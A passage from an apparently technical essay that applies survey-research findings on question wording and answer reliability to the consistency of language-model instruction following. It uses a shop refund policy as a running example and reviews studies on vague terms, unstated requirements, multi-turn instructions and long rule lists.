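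The study's main weakness is that the surveys did not assign formats to topics at random. Policy questions mostly had labels only at the ends of the scale, while questions about ideology had a label on every point. If people have firmer views about whether they are conservative than about aid to minorities, full labels will appear to make answers more stable even if they have no effect. Alwin and Krosnick call the influence of question design somewhat ambiguous for this reason.

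Reliability also rose with respondents' schooling, which fits Converse's theory better than Achen's. But schooling gives people practice with multiple-choice questions, so it may help them use the answer options as well as form opinions.

### Labels or branching

Assigning question formats at random can separate the effect of format from the effect of topic. *The Impact of Verbal Labeling of Response Alternatives and Branching* (Krosnick and Berent, 1990) reports four experiments that did this. They used a simpler measure than reliability, the percentage of answers that people repeated exactly in a second interview one to three months later.

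Survey researchers compared ordinary seven-point scales, labeled only at the ends, with branching questions, which split the decision into steps. A branching question might first ask whether someone is a Republican, a Democrat or an independent. It would then ask party supporters how strong their support is, and independents which party they lean toward. The answers place each person on the same seven-point scale, and every point has a verbal meaning.

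In a national sample of about 490 people, the branching format raised the share of repeated answers from 44% to 57%. That comparison changed the labels and the branching together, and only the last experiment, with a little over 100 students, varied them separately.

| Format | Answers repeated |
|---|---|
| Labels at the ends only | 58.9% |
| Labels on every point | 57.8% |
| Labels on every point, with branching | 68.0% |

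The labels alone added nothing, so Krosnick and Berent credited the branching. The evidence for this is thin. Each format had about 35 students, and the result barely passed the usual significance threshold in a test that treated each student's five answers as coming from five different people. Branching also made little difference on two of the five topics. *The Science of Asking Questions*, a 2003 review of the field by Schaeffer and Presser, still listed labeling every category among the design choices that should improve reliability or validity.

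An earlier experiment in the series suggests why branching might help. Among people who had first placed themselves one step from either end of the scale, 62% of answers were the same a month later with branching, compared with 28% without it. At the ends themselves, the two formats did not differ significantly. People near a boundary between options are most likely to cross it, much as a model's decision is most likely to vary when two options have nearly equal scores. Branching spares people some of the closest choices, such as deciding directly between "weak Democrat" and "independent who leans Democratic".

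The national experiment also tested a "don't know" option, which raised the share of people giving that answer from 2.5% to 10.7%. People repeated 52.9% of their other answers with the option and 49.2% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Krosnick and Berent took this as a challenge to the idea that people without opinions answer at random. But the option removed only about 8% of people. If all of them would otherwise have picked one of seven points at random, the repeat rate without the option would have been about 50%, close to the actual 49.2%. The experiment was too small to settle the question.

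Differences in question format can make opinions on one topic look steadier than opinions on another. Political scientists had long believed that Americans' party loyalties were much steadier than their policy views, but the surveys behind this belief, from the 1970s and 1980, had measured party loyalty with branching questions and policy views with scales labeled only at the ends. With those formats, people in the 1989 sample repeated 67% of their answers about party and 40% of their answers about policy. When both topics used branching questions, the policy figure rose to 54%, so question format accounted for about half of the apparent difference. Similarly, a test that finds a model steadier on refunds than on complaints could mislead if the two tasks ask for different forms of answer.

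### Predicting quality from a question's features

Later researchers collected enough experiments to study many features at once. The Survey Quality Predictor, a free online tool, estimates a question's quality from a coded description of its form and language. *Predicting the Validity and Reliability of Survey Questions* (Felderer, Repke and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind version 3.0.

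Its data come from experiments that measure the same attitudes repeatedly by different methods. A typical experiment asks about three related topics, each with three different answer formats. This makes it possible to separate random error from the steady influence of a format, such as some people's habit of avoiding the ends of a scale. An answer Y is the sum of a stable part T and random error e, and T is the sum of the attitude F and the effect of the method M:

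Y = T + e  T = F + M

reliability = Var(T) / Var(Y)  validity = Var(F) / Var(T)

Suppose random error accounts for 20% of the variance in answers and the method for 8%. Reliability is then 0.80 and validity is 72/80, or 0.90. Their product, 0.72, is the share of the variance that reflects the attitude. A question can score highly on validity in this narrow sense and still measure the wrong attitude, because the tool doesn't take the meaning of the words into account.

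Felderer and colleagues used 6,218 questions from more than 600 such experiments, in up to 28 languages. They compared four prediction methods and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. To find out which features mattered, they shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

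The topic of the question and the kind of concept it asks about, such as a feeling or an evaluation, were the best predictors of both reliability and validity. The number of answer categories and the order of their labels also ranked high. No feature of the visual layout reached the top 15, and features of the introductory text were among the weakest predictors. The importance of topic agrees with the earlier American results and suggests that rewording can improve questions about some subjects only to a limited extent.

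These rankings do not show what would happen if someone changed a question. The experiments varied only some of the features, and the rest were already part of the questions researchers had chosen. Most of the questions came from the European Social Survey, so a feature that rarely varied in that survey had little chance to show an effect.

The forest model's reported accuracy needs similar caution. The model explains 82% of the variance in reliability, but Felderer and colleagues calculated this on the same questions they had used to train it. On questions held back from training, its mean squared error was 0.0046, which means a typical error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.08 for a much simpler linear model. The forest model also badly overestimated the reliability of several of the least reliable questions, which are the ones a survey designer most needs to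 find.

### Words that people misread consistently

Unclear words can bias survey results without making answers unstable. In 1992 the survey methodologist Floyd Fowler examined seven questions based on ones from American national health surveys. Pretests showed that each contained at least one poorly defined term. When he rewrote the questions to define these terms, the survey estimates changed significantly. Random, balanced misreadings would have tended to cancel out in the averages, so people had evidently misread the original questions in a consistent direction, which biased the results.

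The psychologists Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad studied what happens when interviewers are allowed to explain a question. Standard practice discourages this, because every respondent is supposed to hear the same words. Under the strictest rules, an interviewer who is asked for help can only repeat the question or say "whatever it means to you".

Schober, Conrad and Fricker (2004), in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews*, had 55 professional interviewers telephone 109 people in a laboratory. The questions came from US government surveys, which had official definitions of the key terms. Respondents answered for fictional people whose circumstances they could see on paper, so every question had a correct answer. Half of the cases were straightforward, such as a receipt for a table for a question about buying household furniture. The other half were complicated,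 such as a receipt for a floor lamp, which the official definition of furniture excludes, so the correct answer was no.

Nearly all answers about straightforward cases were correct under every interviewing method, but accuracy on complicated cases depended on how freely the interviewer could explain.

| Explanations allowed | Correct answers in complicated cases | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
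| None | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
| On request, in the official words | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| On request, in the interviewer's own words | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Also unprompted, in the official words | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Also unprompted, in the interviewer's own words | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

So people understood the same wording differently. Extra explanation helped only when it addressed the difficulty. In 46 complicated cases, the interviewer gave accurate but irrelevant parts of a definition, and respondents got 33% right, hardly better than with no explanation. Interviewers also spent some of the extra time on straightforward cases that needed no discussion.

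Respondents often failed to notice that they needed help, so waiting for them to ask was not enough. When explanations were available, they requested one in only 47% of the complicated cases. *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* (Conrad and Schober, 2005) describes a web version in which people could click on a term for its definition. They did so in 83% of complicated cases when the instructions told them to check that they had understood correctly, but in 23% when the instructions only mentioned that definitions were available.

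A field study in the same article shows that more stable answers can be less accurate. Interviewers asked 227 people across the United States ten questions about housing and purchases, and other interviewers repeated the questions a week later. When the second interviewer followed the strict rules, 11% of answers changed. When the second interviewer could explain the terms, 22% changed, and the purchases people now listed were much more likely to fit the official definitions. A researcher who looked only at consistency would have preferred the strict interviews, even though people more often repeated their mistakes in them.

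Schaeffer and Presser advise survey designers who define a term in the question itself to put the definition first, because people start to answer before they have heard a definition that comes last. They also warn that people concentrate on any examples a definition includes. For complicated concepts, they suggest breaking the definition into a series of simple questions. One survey item about how often people had seen or talked to a doctor or medical assistant ended with an instruction not to count visits during a hospital stay. The revised version has separate questions about hospital stays, visits to a doctor, visits to a nurse or assistant, and advice by telephone.

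### How far the comparison with models holds

The three sources of random error have plausible counterparts in a language model. In the kettle case they might look like this:

| Source of error | In a survey respondent | In the refund assistant | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attitude | Has never thought about the issue | Neither training nor the instruction favors granting or refusing at 45 days | State a time limit |
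| Ambiguous internal cues | Has reasons for both answers | Training favors both pleasing customers and protecting the shop | State which aim takes priority |
| Ambiguous answer options | Finds no answer that fits | The reasoning points to a partial refund, but the software accepts only "grant" or "deny" | Add an option or define the existing ones |

This is a hypothesis about models, and studies of people cannot confirm it. It is useful because the causes need different remedies. For example, adding a "partial refund" option will not help an assistant that has no basis for choosing between granting and refusing a refund.

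Zaller and Feldman's account seems the closest fit for models that reason before they answer. One run may mention early on that the customer has hardly used the kettle, and another that 45 days is more than six weeks. The two runs can then reach opposite decisions from the same instruction. Someone who controls the model could test this by saving the reasoning from many runs and generating the final decision several times from each. If the decision hardly varies when the reasoning is the same but differs when the reasoning changes, the considerations that came up are causing the instability.

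Converse's explanation, that people with no opinion may answer at random, applies less well to language models. A model with no relevant training can still answer consistently, for example by choosing whichever option comes first. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal that such answers are arbitrary, just as it did not reveal how much Gemini's choice of genes depended on the prompt.

Research on definitions may be a better guide to instructions than research on attitudes. An attitude question is meant to discover what people already think, so nobody can check an answer against the truth. A government survey question about furniture has an official definition behind it, much as the shop's owner has, or could have, a rule in mind for refunds. A strict interviewer who says "whatever it means to you" leaves the respondent to interpret the term, as the owner leaves the model to interpret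 "a reasonable time". The owner's position is worse because survey respondents misread a term in various ways, and some of their errors cancel out. If a single model handles every conversation, one consistent misreading affects every customer in the same situation.

Answer stability is much easier to study in models than in people. People may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which makes a question look more reliable than it is. In Alwin and Krosnick's data, average reliability was 0.72 when the interviews were about two months apart but only 0.51 when they were two years apart, and they suspected that memory was part of the reason. Krosnick and Berent tested for this effect in one of their experiments and found that students who said they remembered their first answers were no more consistent than the others. People also change their minds between interviews, so researchers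 need three interviews and a set of assumptions to estimate random error.

A model has neither problem if each run starts a new conversation and the product stores nothing from earlier ones. In survey reliability theory, a person's true score is the average answer they would give over endless repetitions of the question, which nobody could carry out. With a model, a tester can run the kettle case 1,000 times and count the refunds.

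The reliability figures from surveys do not transfer, however, because reliability depends on the population as well as the question. Suppose the same question is asked in two countries, and random error has a variance of 1 in both. In a country with sharply divided opinions, the variance of true positions might be 4, which gives a reliability of 4/5, or 0.80. In a country where people mostly agree, that variance might be 0.25, which gives a reliability of 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

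Survey reliability is measured across a group of people, so a tester studying a single model must substitute a set of cases or other models for the people. If the tester uses refund cases, the result depends on how varied the cases are, as Krippendorff's alpha does. Using different models creates another problem, because a survey question is supposed to reveal differences between people, whereas the shop's owner wants every model to treat the same kettle the same way. As an instruction gets closer to that goal, the variance of true positions shrinks and the reliability coefficient falls toward zero, even if very little random error remains. For instructions, it is therefore better to report the run-to-run variance on each case than to convert it into a survey-style reliability score.

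## Vague terms and missing requirements

An instruction can leave a decision open by using a vague term or by leaving out a requirement. Suppose a shop owner writes, "Grant refunds requested within a reasonable time." The term "reasonable time" is vague because people can reasonably disagree about whether it covers some requests. The instruction also doesn't mention the condition of the goods. If the owner would never refund a kettle that a customer has used every morning, the instruction is underspecified, meaning that it omits a requirement its author cares about.

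A missing requirement is harder to find than a vague term, which an editor can spot by reading the text. The business owner may notice the omission only after the assistant refunds the wrong item. The two problems can also overlap. For example, "within 30 days" looks exact but doesn't specify whether the count starts with the order or the delivery.

### How an open question becomes a different decision

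A model's response depends on what it takes the instruction to mean and on what it does given that meaning. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, express this as a sum over everything a user might have meant. For the refund assistant, the sum is

P(grant) = Σ P(grant | reading) · P(reading | instruction and case)

A vague term makes behavior unstable only when its plausible readings lead to different decisions. Suppose an assistant is told to grant refunds requested within "a reasonable time". It takes this to mean 30 days with probability 0.6 and 60 days with probability 0.4, then applies its reading faithfully. If a customer asks to return a kettle after 45 days, the assistant grants the refund in 40% of runs, so its self-agreement, the chance that two runs reach the same decision, is 52%. Self-agreement is 100% for a request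 after 10 days, which both readings allow, and for one after 90 days, which both refuse.

Token sampling determines which reading of a vague term the model follows. A model that reasons before it answers may write that a reasonable time is about one month in one run and about two months in another. In a model that answers immediately, the competing readings can still leave "grant" and "refuse" with similar scores.

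When instructions omit a requirement, the model has to supply a whole condition instead of interpreting a word. Suppose a shop's instructions allow returns "within 30 days of delivery", and on day 25 a customer asks to return a kettle she has used daily. Even though the time limit is exact, one run may refuse the return because it assumes that shops take back only unused goods, while another may accept it because it considers only the deadline.

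Neither problem causes much run-to-run variance if training has left the model with one assumption that it nearly always makes.

### Ambiguous return policies

Borkakoty and colleagues provide the most direct measurements of instability under an ambiguous policy. Their simulated customers make return requests that depend on unclear clauses in Amazon's policy. GPT-4.1 searched the policy for ambiguities, and two experts checked its findings. The researchers sorted the ambiguities into five types.

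| Type | Example from the policy | Share of tasks | Mean self-agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Items must be in "original or unused condition", which Amazon does not define | 85% | 47% |
| Coordination | Tags, seals and packaging must all be intact, but it is unclear whether one failure rules out a refund or reduces it | 85% | 43% |
| Incompleteness | Certain luxury items are an exception, but the policy does not identify them | 55% | 44% |
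| Missing condition | Customers should not combine orders in one return, but the policy gives no consequence | 53% | 37% |
| Semantic ambiguity | A late fee depends on what counts as a drop-off by the "return by date" | 18% | 51% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a typical task contains about three types. The last column averages the results for four models. Its margins of error are 11 to 14 percentage points for most types and wider for semantic ambiguity, so the data do not show whether vague words or missing conditions cause more instability.

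For these figures, the researchers chose 98 scenarios, each pairing a return request with a customer personality, and ran every model three times on each. Mean self-agreement was 44.7%, ranging from 28.6% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 69.5% for GPT-4.1. GPT-5 scored 34.2% and Qwen3.6 scored 46.7%. Two outcomes drawn at random from the full set of conversations would match about 20% of the time, so gpt-oss-120b did little better than chance. GPT-4.1 tends to favor the same few outcomes, which makes chance matches more likely. After a correction for chance, its agreement was 0.47, where 1 is perfect.

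GPT-4o mini played the simulated customer at a temperature of 0.8, so the assistant also received different messages in each run. Borkakoty and colleagues acknowledge that isolating the assistant's own variance would require replaying fixed customer messages.

The choice of tasks also raises the measured instability. The team ran a model three times on each of 60 candidate tasks and got differing outcomes on 35. It kept all 35 but only 5 of the 25 stable ones. In the original pool, about four in ten ambiguous requests got the same outcome in all three runs.

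DRIP-R shows that these models are unstable on ambiguous requests, but not how much of the instability a clearer policy would remove. Measuring that would require comparing how often repeated runs agree under the unclear policy and under a clear one. DRIP-R includes a control that reran 80 scenarios with added text that resolved each ambiguity, and a language model judge rated adherence to the policy 0.26 points higher on a five-point scale. But the judge rated the quality of the conversations, and the paper does not report whether repeated runs agreed more often.

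A smaller test with airline bookings suggests that overlapping outcome labels add to the problem. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 each handled 100 scenarios three times under a policy based on Ryanair's. GPT-4.1's outcome varied between runs in 16 scenarios, and GPT-5's in 46. When the researchers merged labels that meant nearly the same thing, GPT-5's count fell to 23. The retail outcomes also include similar options, such as a full refund and a refund by gift card.

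### Unstable decisions on the same few policies

*PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) avoids the problem of the changing customer because it tested contract review on fixed texts. GPT-4.1 had to decide whether each of five real contracts complied with each of 95 guidelines from a company's internal rules for confidentiality agreements, which makes 475 decisions. The company's legal team supplied or checked the correct answers. The researchers ran each of four prompts ten times at temperature zero.

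Depending on the prompt, the model was right in 74% to 76% of single runs (pass^1) but right in all ten runs (pass^10) for only 65% to 69% of decisions, a drop of 6.8 to 8.9 percentage points. Even its single-run accuracy was lower than the 86.5% that a reviewer would have scored by marking every contract as compliant. The model flagged far too many acceptable clauses.

The unstable decisions clustered on certain guidelines, six of which produced them in all five contracts under at least one prompt. Chance cannot plausibly explain this, because if a fifth of all decisions varied at random, only about one guideline in 3,000 would vary in all five contracts. Malik and colleagues attribute the instability to ambiguity in how the guidelines apply to the contracts. They did not measure ambiguity separately, however, so the guidelines' length or complexity could also be responsible.

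They also tested clearer wording. One guideline concerned contracts that treat information as confidential without requiring anyone to mark it. The original rule covered written information with no marking requirement and spoken information with no written confirmation. The tightened version listed equivalent terms, such as "legend" for "marking", and also covered contracts that waive marking altogether. The table shows the effect of rewriting all the guidelines this way.

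| What GPT-4.1 received | pass^1 | pass^10 | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guideline | 76.1% | 69.1% | 7.0 |
| Tightened rule | 82.0% | 77.2% | 4.8 |
| Original guideline and tightened rule | 84.4% | 79.3% | 5.1 |
| Narrow questions, combined by a logic program | 93.4% | 92.1% | 1.3 |

The tightened rules made the model right more often but removed only about a third of the drop. Having a logic program make the final decision removed much more. In the last row, the model answered narrow true-or-false questions, such as whether the contract requires written information to carry a confidentiality label, and the program combined the answers. All ten runs agreed on 97% of these decisions. The approach resembles the survey designers' advice to break a complicated definition into a series of simple questions.

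More exact wording can also introduce errors. One of the narrow questions asked whether information had to carry a label "at the time of disclosure". This unintended time limit could lead the model to overlook valid labeling requirements, so the team removed the phrase.

### Requirements that nobody stated

Developers often rely on a model to fill in what their prompts leave out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well this works for trip advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. For each task they assembled 20 plausible requirements from existing prompts, brainstorming and an analysis of model errors. A travel assistant, for example, should mention visa rules and warn about weather that could spoil a planned activity. The researchers wrote prompts each stating ten of the 20, then checked the outputs against all of them. A language model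 did most of the checking and agreed with human reviewers about 96% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of a prompt lowered the share of outputs that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by as much as 93 points. But in 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did this for 71% of formatting requirements, such as opening with a summary, but for only 23% of conditional ones, such as mentioning visas if a trip is abroad. The models met 65% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out, so developers did not seem to know which requirements they needed to state.

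Whether a model met an unstated requirement depended heavily on the rest of the prompt. The success rate for an unstated requirement had a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points across prompts, more than twice the figure for a stated one. When conflicting requirements were excluded, the standard deviations were 7.9 points for unstated requirements and 0.8 for stated ones. These figures measure variation between prompts that asked for different things, not between repeated runs of the same prompt. Part of the difference arises because stated requirements have higher success rates. Even so, editing one part of a prompt may change behavior that the prompt never mentions.

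Models also met unstated requirements less consistently than stated ones from one version to the next. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Meta's Llama 3. Success rates fell by more than 20 percentage points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the proportion for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce skimmable text. A developer who had never asked for skimmable text would have had no test to detect the change.

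Stating every requirement in the prompt did not ensure that models met them all. Models met a single requirement 98.7% of the time on average, but with 19 in the same prompt, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. A few requirements contradicted each other, such as making a description easy to skim while avoiding special formatting, but contradictions did not explain many of the losses. GPT-4o's success at using analogies and examples to explain code fell by 81 points, which the researchers attribute to the model's limited ability to follow many instructions together.

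They therefore tried a program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state. For Llama 3.3, it raised the overall success rate by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%, largely by dropping requirements the model already met. But each dropped requirement now depends on the model's default behavior, which an update may change. The researchers recommend testing all the requirements, including those left out of the prompt, whenever the model changes. The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may be better at inferring unstated requirements or following longer lists.

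### Clarifying instructions for computer-use agents

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) measured how clearer instructions affect the success of agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They used tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday desktop jobs in which a script checks the result. They changed only the instructions, rewriting them to make the conditions for success explicit, and ran each task three times.

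| Model | pass^1, original | pass^1, clarified | pass^3, original | pass^3, clarified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 68.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 73.1% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 55.5% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

All three models succeeded more often with the clarified instructions. The ratio of pass^3 to pass^1 is a rough measure of whether they also became more stable. It rose from 79% to 85% for GPT-5 and from 87% to 92% for Claude, but slipped from 70% to 69% for Kimi, which completed more tasks without its successes becoming more repeatable. Because the ratio tends to rise with the success rate, the gains for GPT-5 and Claude may overstate the separate effect on stability.

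The researchers could see the scoring script when they wrote the clarifications. Their clarifications were probably more useful than an ordinary author's would be, because they addressed exactly the details that the script checks. A shop owner clarifying a refund policy has no such script and must first work out what he wants.

Removing randomness was a less dependable remedy. In a separate test with three smaller open models, the team set the temperature to zero and used routines whose results do not depend on batch size. Pass^3 rose for two models but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third, a version of Qwen. The share of tasks that each model solved in every run was still clearly lower than its average success rate would suggest.

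Feedback during the work helped more than clarification beforehand. After a failed attempt, a simulated user who knew the scoring criteria explained what was wrong, and the agent could try again up to five times. Pass^3 reached 63% for GPT-5, 71% for Claude and 63% for Kimi. With the same number of retries, agents that learned only that they had failed reached 56%, 67% and 50%, so the explanations helped beyond the extra attempts. Real customers can explain only the errors they notice, and they have little reason to report a refund they should not have received.

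### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often supply missing details later in a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studied the effect of this by splitting 600 complete instructions into small pieces. The instructions covered six tasks, including programming, database queries and arithmetic. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages reveal how many snowballs he makes per hour, how many he needs and how fast they melt.

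The 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they received the instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received it all at once. They kept 95% of their original performance when all the reworded pieces were listed in a single message, so the rewording does not explain the drop.

Most of the loss came from instability. For each instruction, the researchers ran ten conversations and compared the 90th percentile of the scores, which they call aptitude, with the 10th percentile. Aptitude fell by 16%, while the gap between the two percentiles grew by 112%, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale. The models could often still do the task, but their success varied much more from one conversation to the next.

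The conversations suggest that this happens because the model answers before it has all the information and fills the gaps with assumptions. When a later message contradicts an assumption, the model tends to patch its earlier answer instead of starting again. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to produce the effect.

Setting the temperature to zero did little to make results consistent when instructions arrived piecemeal. With complete instructions, it cut GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. In the piecemeal conversations, a gap of about 30 points remained even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature zero. A tiny difference in an early message can lead the model to make a different assumption.

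Restating all the information in a final message recovered some of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93% with the complete instruction, 59% when it received the instruction in pieces, and 77% when the restatement followed the pieces. The earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation, which may be why it did not recover fully.

Liu and colleagues dispute that the models are to blame. They argue that because training rewards helpful answers, models sensibly respond to an incomplete request by guessing what an average user would want. On this view, neither a larger model nor more training can close the gap, because the missing information is not in the conversation. They propose having a second model rewrite the conversation as one explicit instruction before it reaches the assistant, and report that this substantially reduces the loss.

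Their argument explains the early guesses better than the final failures. By the last message, the simulated user has supplied every piece, and the same models succeed when they receive those pieces as a list. They still fail in the conversation because they do not abandon their guesses. Training seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to match the answers they gave when the instructions were complete, and to wait to answer until they had enough information. It describes the failure as "largely closeable".

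The effect persisted in late 2026 but was no longer universal. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. Most became less accurate and less reliable when a question arrived in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance. For some search methods, merging the conversation into a single question eliminated the loss.

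*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests whether models can tell when information is missing and they should wait to answer. It uses 1,661 points in conversations, each labeled as answerable or underspecified. Human reviewers found that the first version of the test counted some details as essential when they only confirmed what anyone would have assumed. Whether an instruction is underspecified therefore depends partly on what its reader takes for granted.

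### Replacing short definitions with detailed ones

If vague terms cause disagreement, detailed definitions should reduce it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, tested this at Cisco for systems that label harmful conversations. They replaced paragraph-length definitions of harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime with long documents containing required elements, decision rules, exclusions and worked examples. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long. Language models helped write the documents, and people decided what each category should cover.

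Six models labeled 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations per category under both kinds of definition. One label recorded whether anyone intended harm, and the other whether harmful content appeared. The table gives the number of disagreements between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 per 1,000 conversations, weighted to reflect ordinary traffic.

| Category | Intent, short definition | Intent, detailed | Content, short definition | Content, detailed |
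|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 24.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| Non-violent crime | 10.1 | 1.6 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| Hate speech | 2.7 | 0.4 | 12.1 | 1.9 |

The largest reduction was 57-fold, from 22.9 to 0.4, for harassing intent as judged by GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Opus 4.6. Much of the improvement came from exclusions, such as a rule that abuse of a fictional character is not harassment. They also made positive labels rarer, leaving as few as 16 harassment cases in the sample. The figures do not correct for chance agreement, which is high when almost every answer is "no".

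Berlin and Swanda labeled each conversation only once with each model and definition, so they did not measure run-to-run variance. They argue that disagreement between models limits it, and a short calculation supports them. Suppose two models flag a conversation with probabilities p and q. They disagree with each other with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Each disagrees with itself across two runs with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), and therefore

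disagreement between models = average self-disagreement + (p − q)²

The average self-disagreement of two models cannot exceed their disagreement with each other. With the detailed definition of harassing intent, the average for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 was therefore at most about 1 in 1,000, apart from sampling error. This limit does not show how much the detailed definition improved stability between runs, because the earlier disagreements could have been steady differences between the models.

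Across all categories and labels, 191 disagreements remained among the three strongest models. The researchers examined a sample and found that in most cases the models had cited different but real provisions of the document, rather than making mistakes in following it. In more than 20 cases, for instance, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exclusion for educational material. More than 30 involved role-play about real people.

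Adding detail had moved part of the vagueness to a new term, which caused some of the remaining trouble. Each document set a level of caution, such as "high" or "moderate", to settle doubtful cases. Models that read the same level still decided the same case differently, because the word did not specify how suspicious they should be.

Detailed definitions also work only for readers that can apply them. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its family, still disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 about harassing intent in 5.9 of every 1,000 conversations. It tended to react to harmful words and miss the exclusions that followed. On a separate set of test prompts, three human annotators with the full definition of non-violent crime did not all agree on 301 of every 1,000 prompts, compared with 84 for three leading models.

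### Rewriting the refund rule

The shop's owner can apply these findings by replacing "Grant refunds requested within a reasonable time" with a definition, a boundary case and a default:

> Refund the full price if the customer asks no more than 30 days after the delivery date in the order record. Customers may try an item before returning it. For example, refund a kettle that has boiled water a few times, but not one that the customer has broken. If the record has no delivery date, or these rules do not settle the request, transfer the customer to a person.

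| Addition | Source of divergence it removes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Definition: 30 days from the recorded delivery date | Competing readings of "a reasonable time" and of when the count starts | Whether 30 days is what the owner really wants |
| Boundary case: a kettle used a few times | Different assumptions about whether used goods qualify | Heavier use, and goods unlike kettles |
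| Default: transfer to a person | Different guesses when a fact or a rule is missing | Whether the rules "settle" a given request |

Under the new rule, the customer who bought her kettle 45 days ago gets a refund only if it took at least 15 days to arrive. The assistant must look up the delivery date but no longer has to decide what is reasonable. Comparing two dates is much more like the narrow questions that made contract review stable than like a judgment about fairness.

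The boundary case answers a question the old rule left open, but the assistant may rely too heavily on the example, as survey respondents do. It might treat a used kettle as returnable but still give inconsistent answers about used headphones. An owner who sells headphones should also specify whether used ones can be returned.

The default needs the most care because "do not settle the request" is open to interpretation. The assistant can check whether a delivery date is missing, but it may decide in one run that the rules cover a scratched kettle and in another that they do not. The owner can reduce this risk by listing the situations that should go to a person, such as damage in transit or a gift without a receipt, and keeping the general phrase for requests he did not foresee.

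## Many instructions at once and instructions that conflict

The rewritten refund rule already contains several requirements, and a shop's system prompt will add others on delivery, complaints, discounts and tone. A model that reliably follows each rule when given it alone may break some of them when given all of them at once. Sometimes the list is too long for the model. In other cases two rules conflict, and the owner can fix the problem by changing one sentence.

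### The chance of following every rule

Suppose a model follows each of n rules with probability p, and its success on one rule has no effect on the others. It then follows all of them with probability

P(all) = pⁿ

If a model has a 95% chance of following each rule, independently of the others, it has a 60% chance of following all the rules in a list of 10 and a 36% chance in a list of 20. A model can therefore often break at least one rule in a long list, even when each rule is easy to follow.

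Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, compared this baseline with real results. They gave models 216 writing tasks, such as a blog post about sleep. Each task came with one to ten rules about form, such as a ban on commas or a fixed number of bullet points. They combined only rules that a single answer could satisfy together, and a program checked every rule.

| Model | One rule alone | All ten, predicted from that rate | All ten, measured | Each rule among ten | All ten, predicted from that rate |
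|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 100% | 78% | 98% | 82% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 60% | 48% | 93% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 54% | 21% | 85% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 39% | 4% | 74% | 5% |

The predictions here are powers of each model's average rate, but Harada and colleagues found the same pattern when they multiplied the rates of the individual rules. For ten rules, their predictions were off by 34 percentage points on average when they measured each rule's rate alone, but by only 2 when they measured it among nine other rules. So the formula works quite well, but p, the rate for a single rule, falls as the list grows. Yang and colleagues saw a similar fall when they put 19 requirements into one prompt.

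Most of the loss can fall on a single rule. In a second test, models wrote short programs under up to six style rules. When the only rule was to keep every line within 79 characters, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it in 99% of programs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 97%. With five other rules added, those rates fell to 20% and 2%. Testing each rule separately would not reveal this drop.

The share of answers that seemed to follow all ten rules also depended on the checker, rising from 21% when the program judged them to 66% when GPT-4o did.

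These figures are averages, mostly from a decoder that always picks the most likely token, and they can hide instability. For example, two assistants could each have 20 rules and follow 95% of them on average. The first breaks each rule independently in 5% of runs, so the chance that two runs break exactly the same rules is (0.95² + 0.05²)²⁰, or about 14%. The second always follows the same 19 rules and never follows the twentieth, so every run breaks the same rule.

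### How many rules a model can hold

In 2025 Jaroslawicz and colleagues published IFScale, which asks a model to write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. When given 500, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes three patterns of decline. Compliance fell steadily for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and steeply from the start for GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost flawless up to a critical number of words, then deteriorated quickly and became unstable. IFScale tested five random word lists of each length rather than repeating one prompt.

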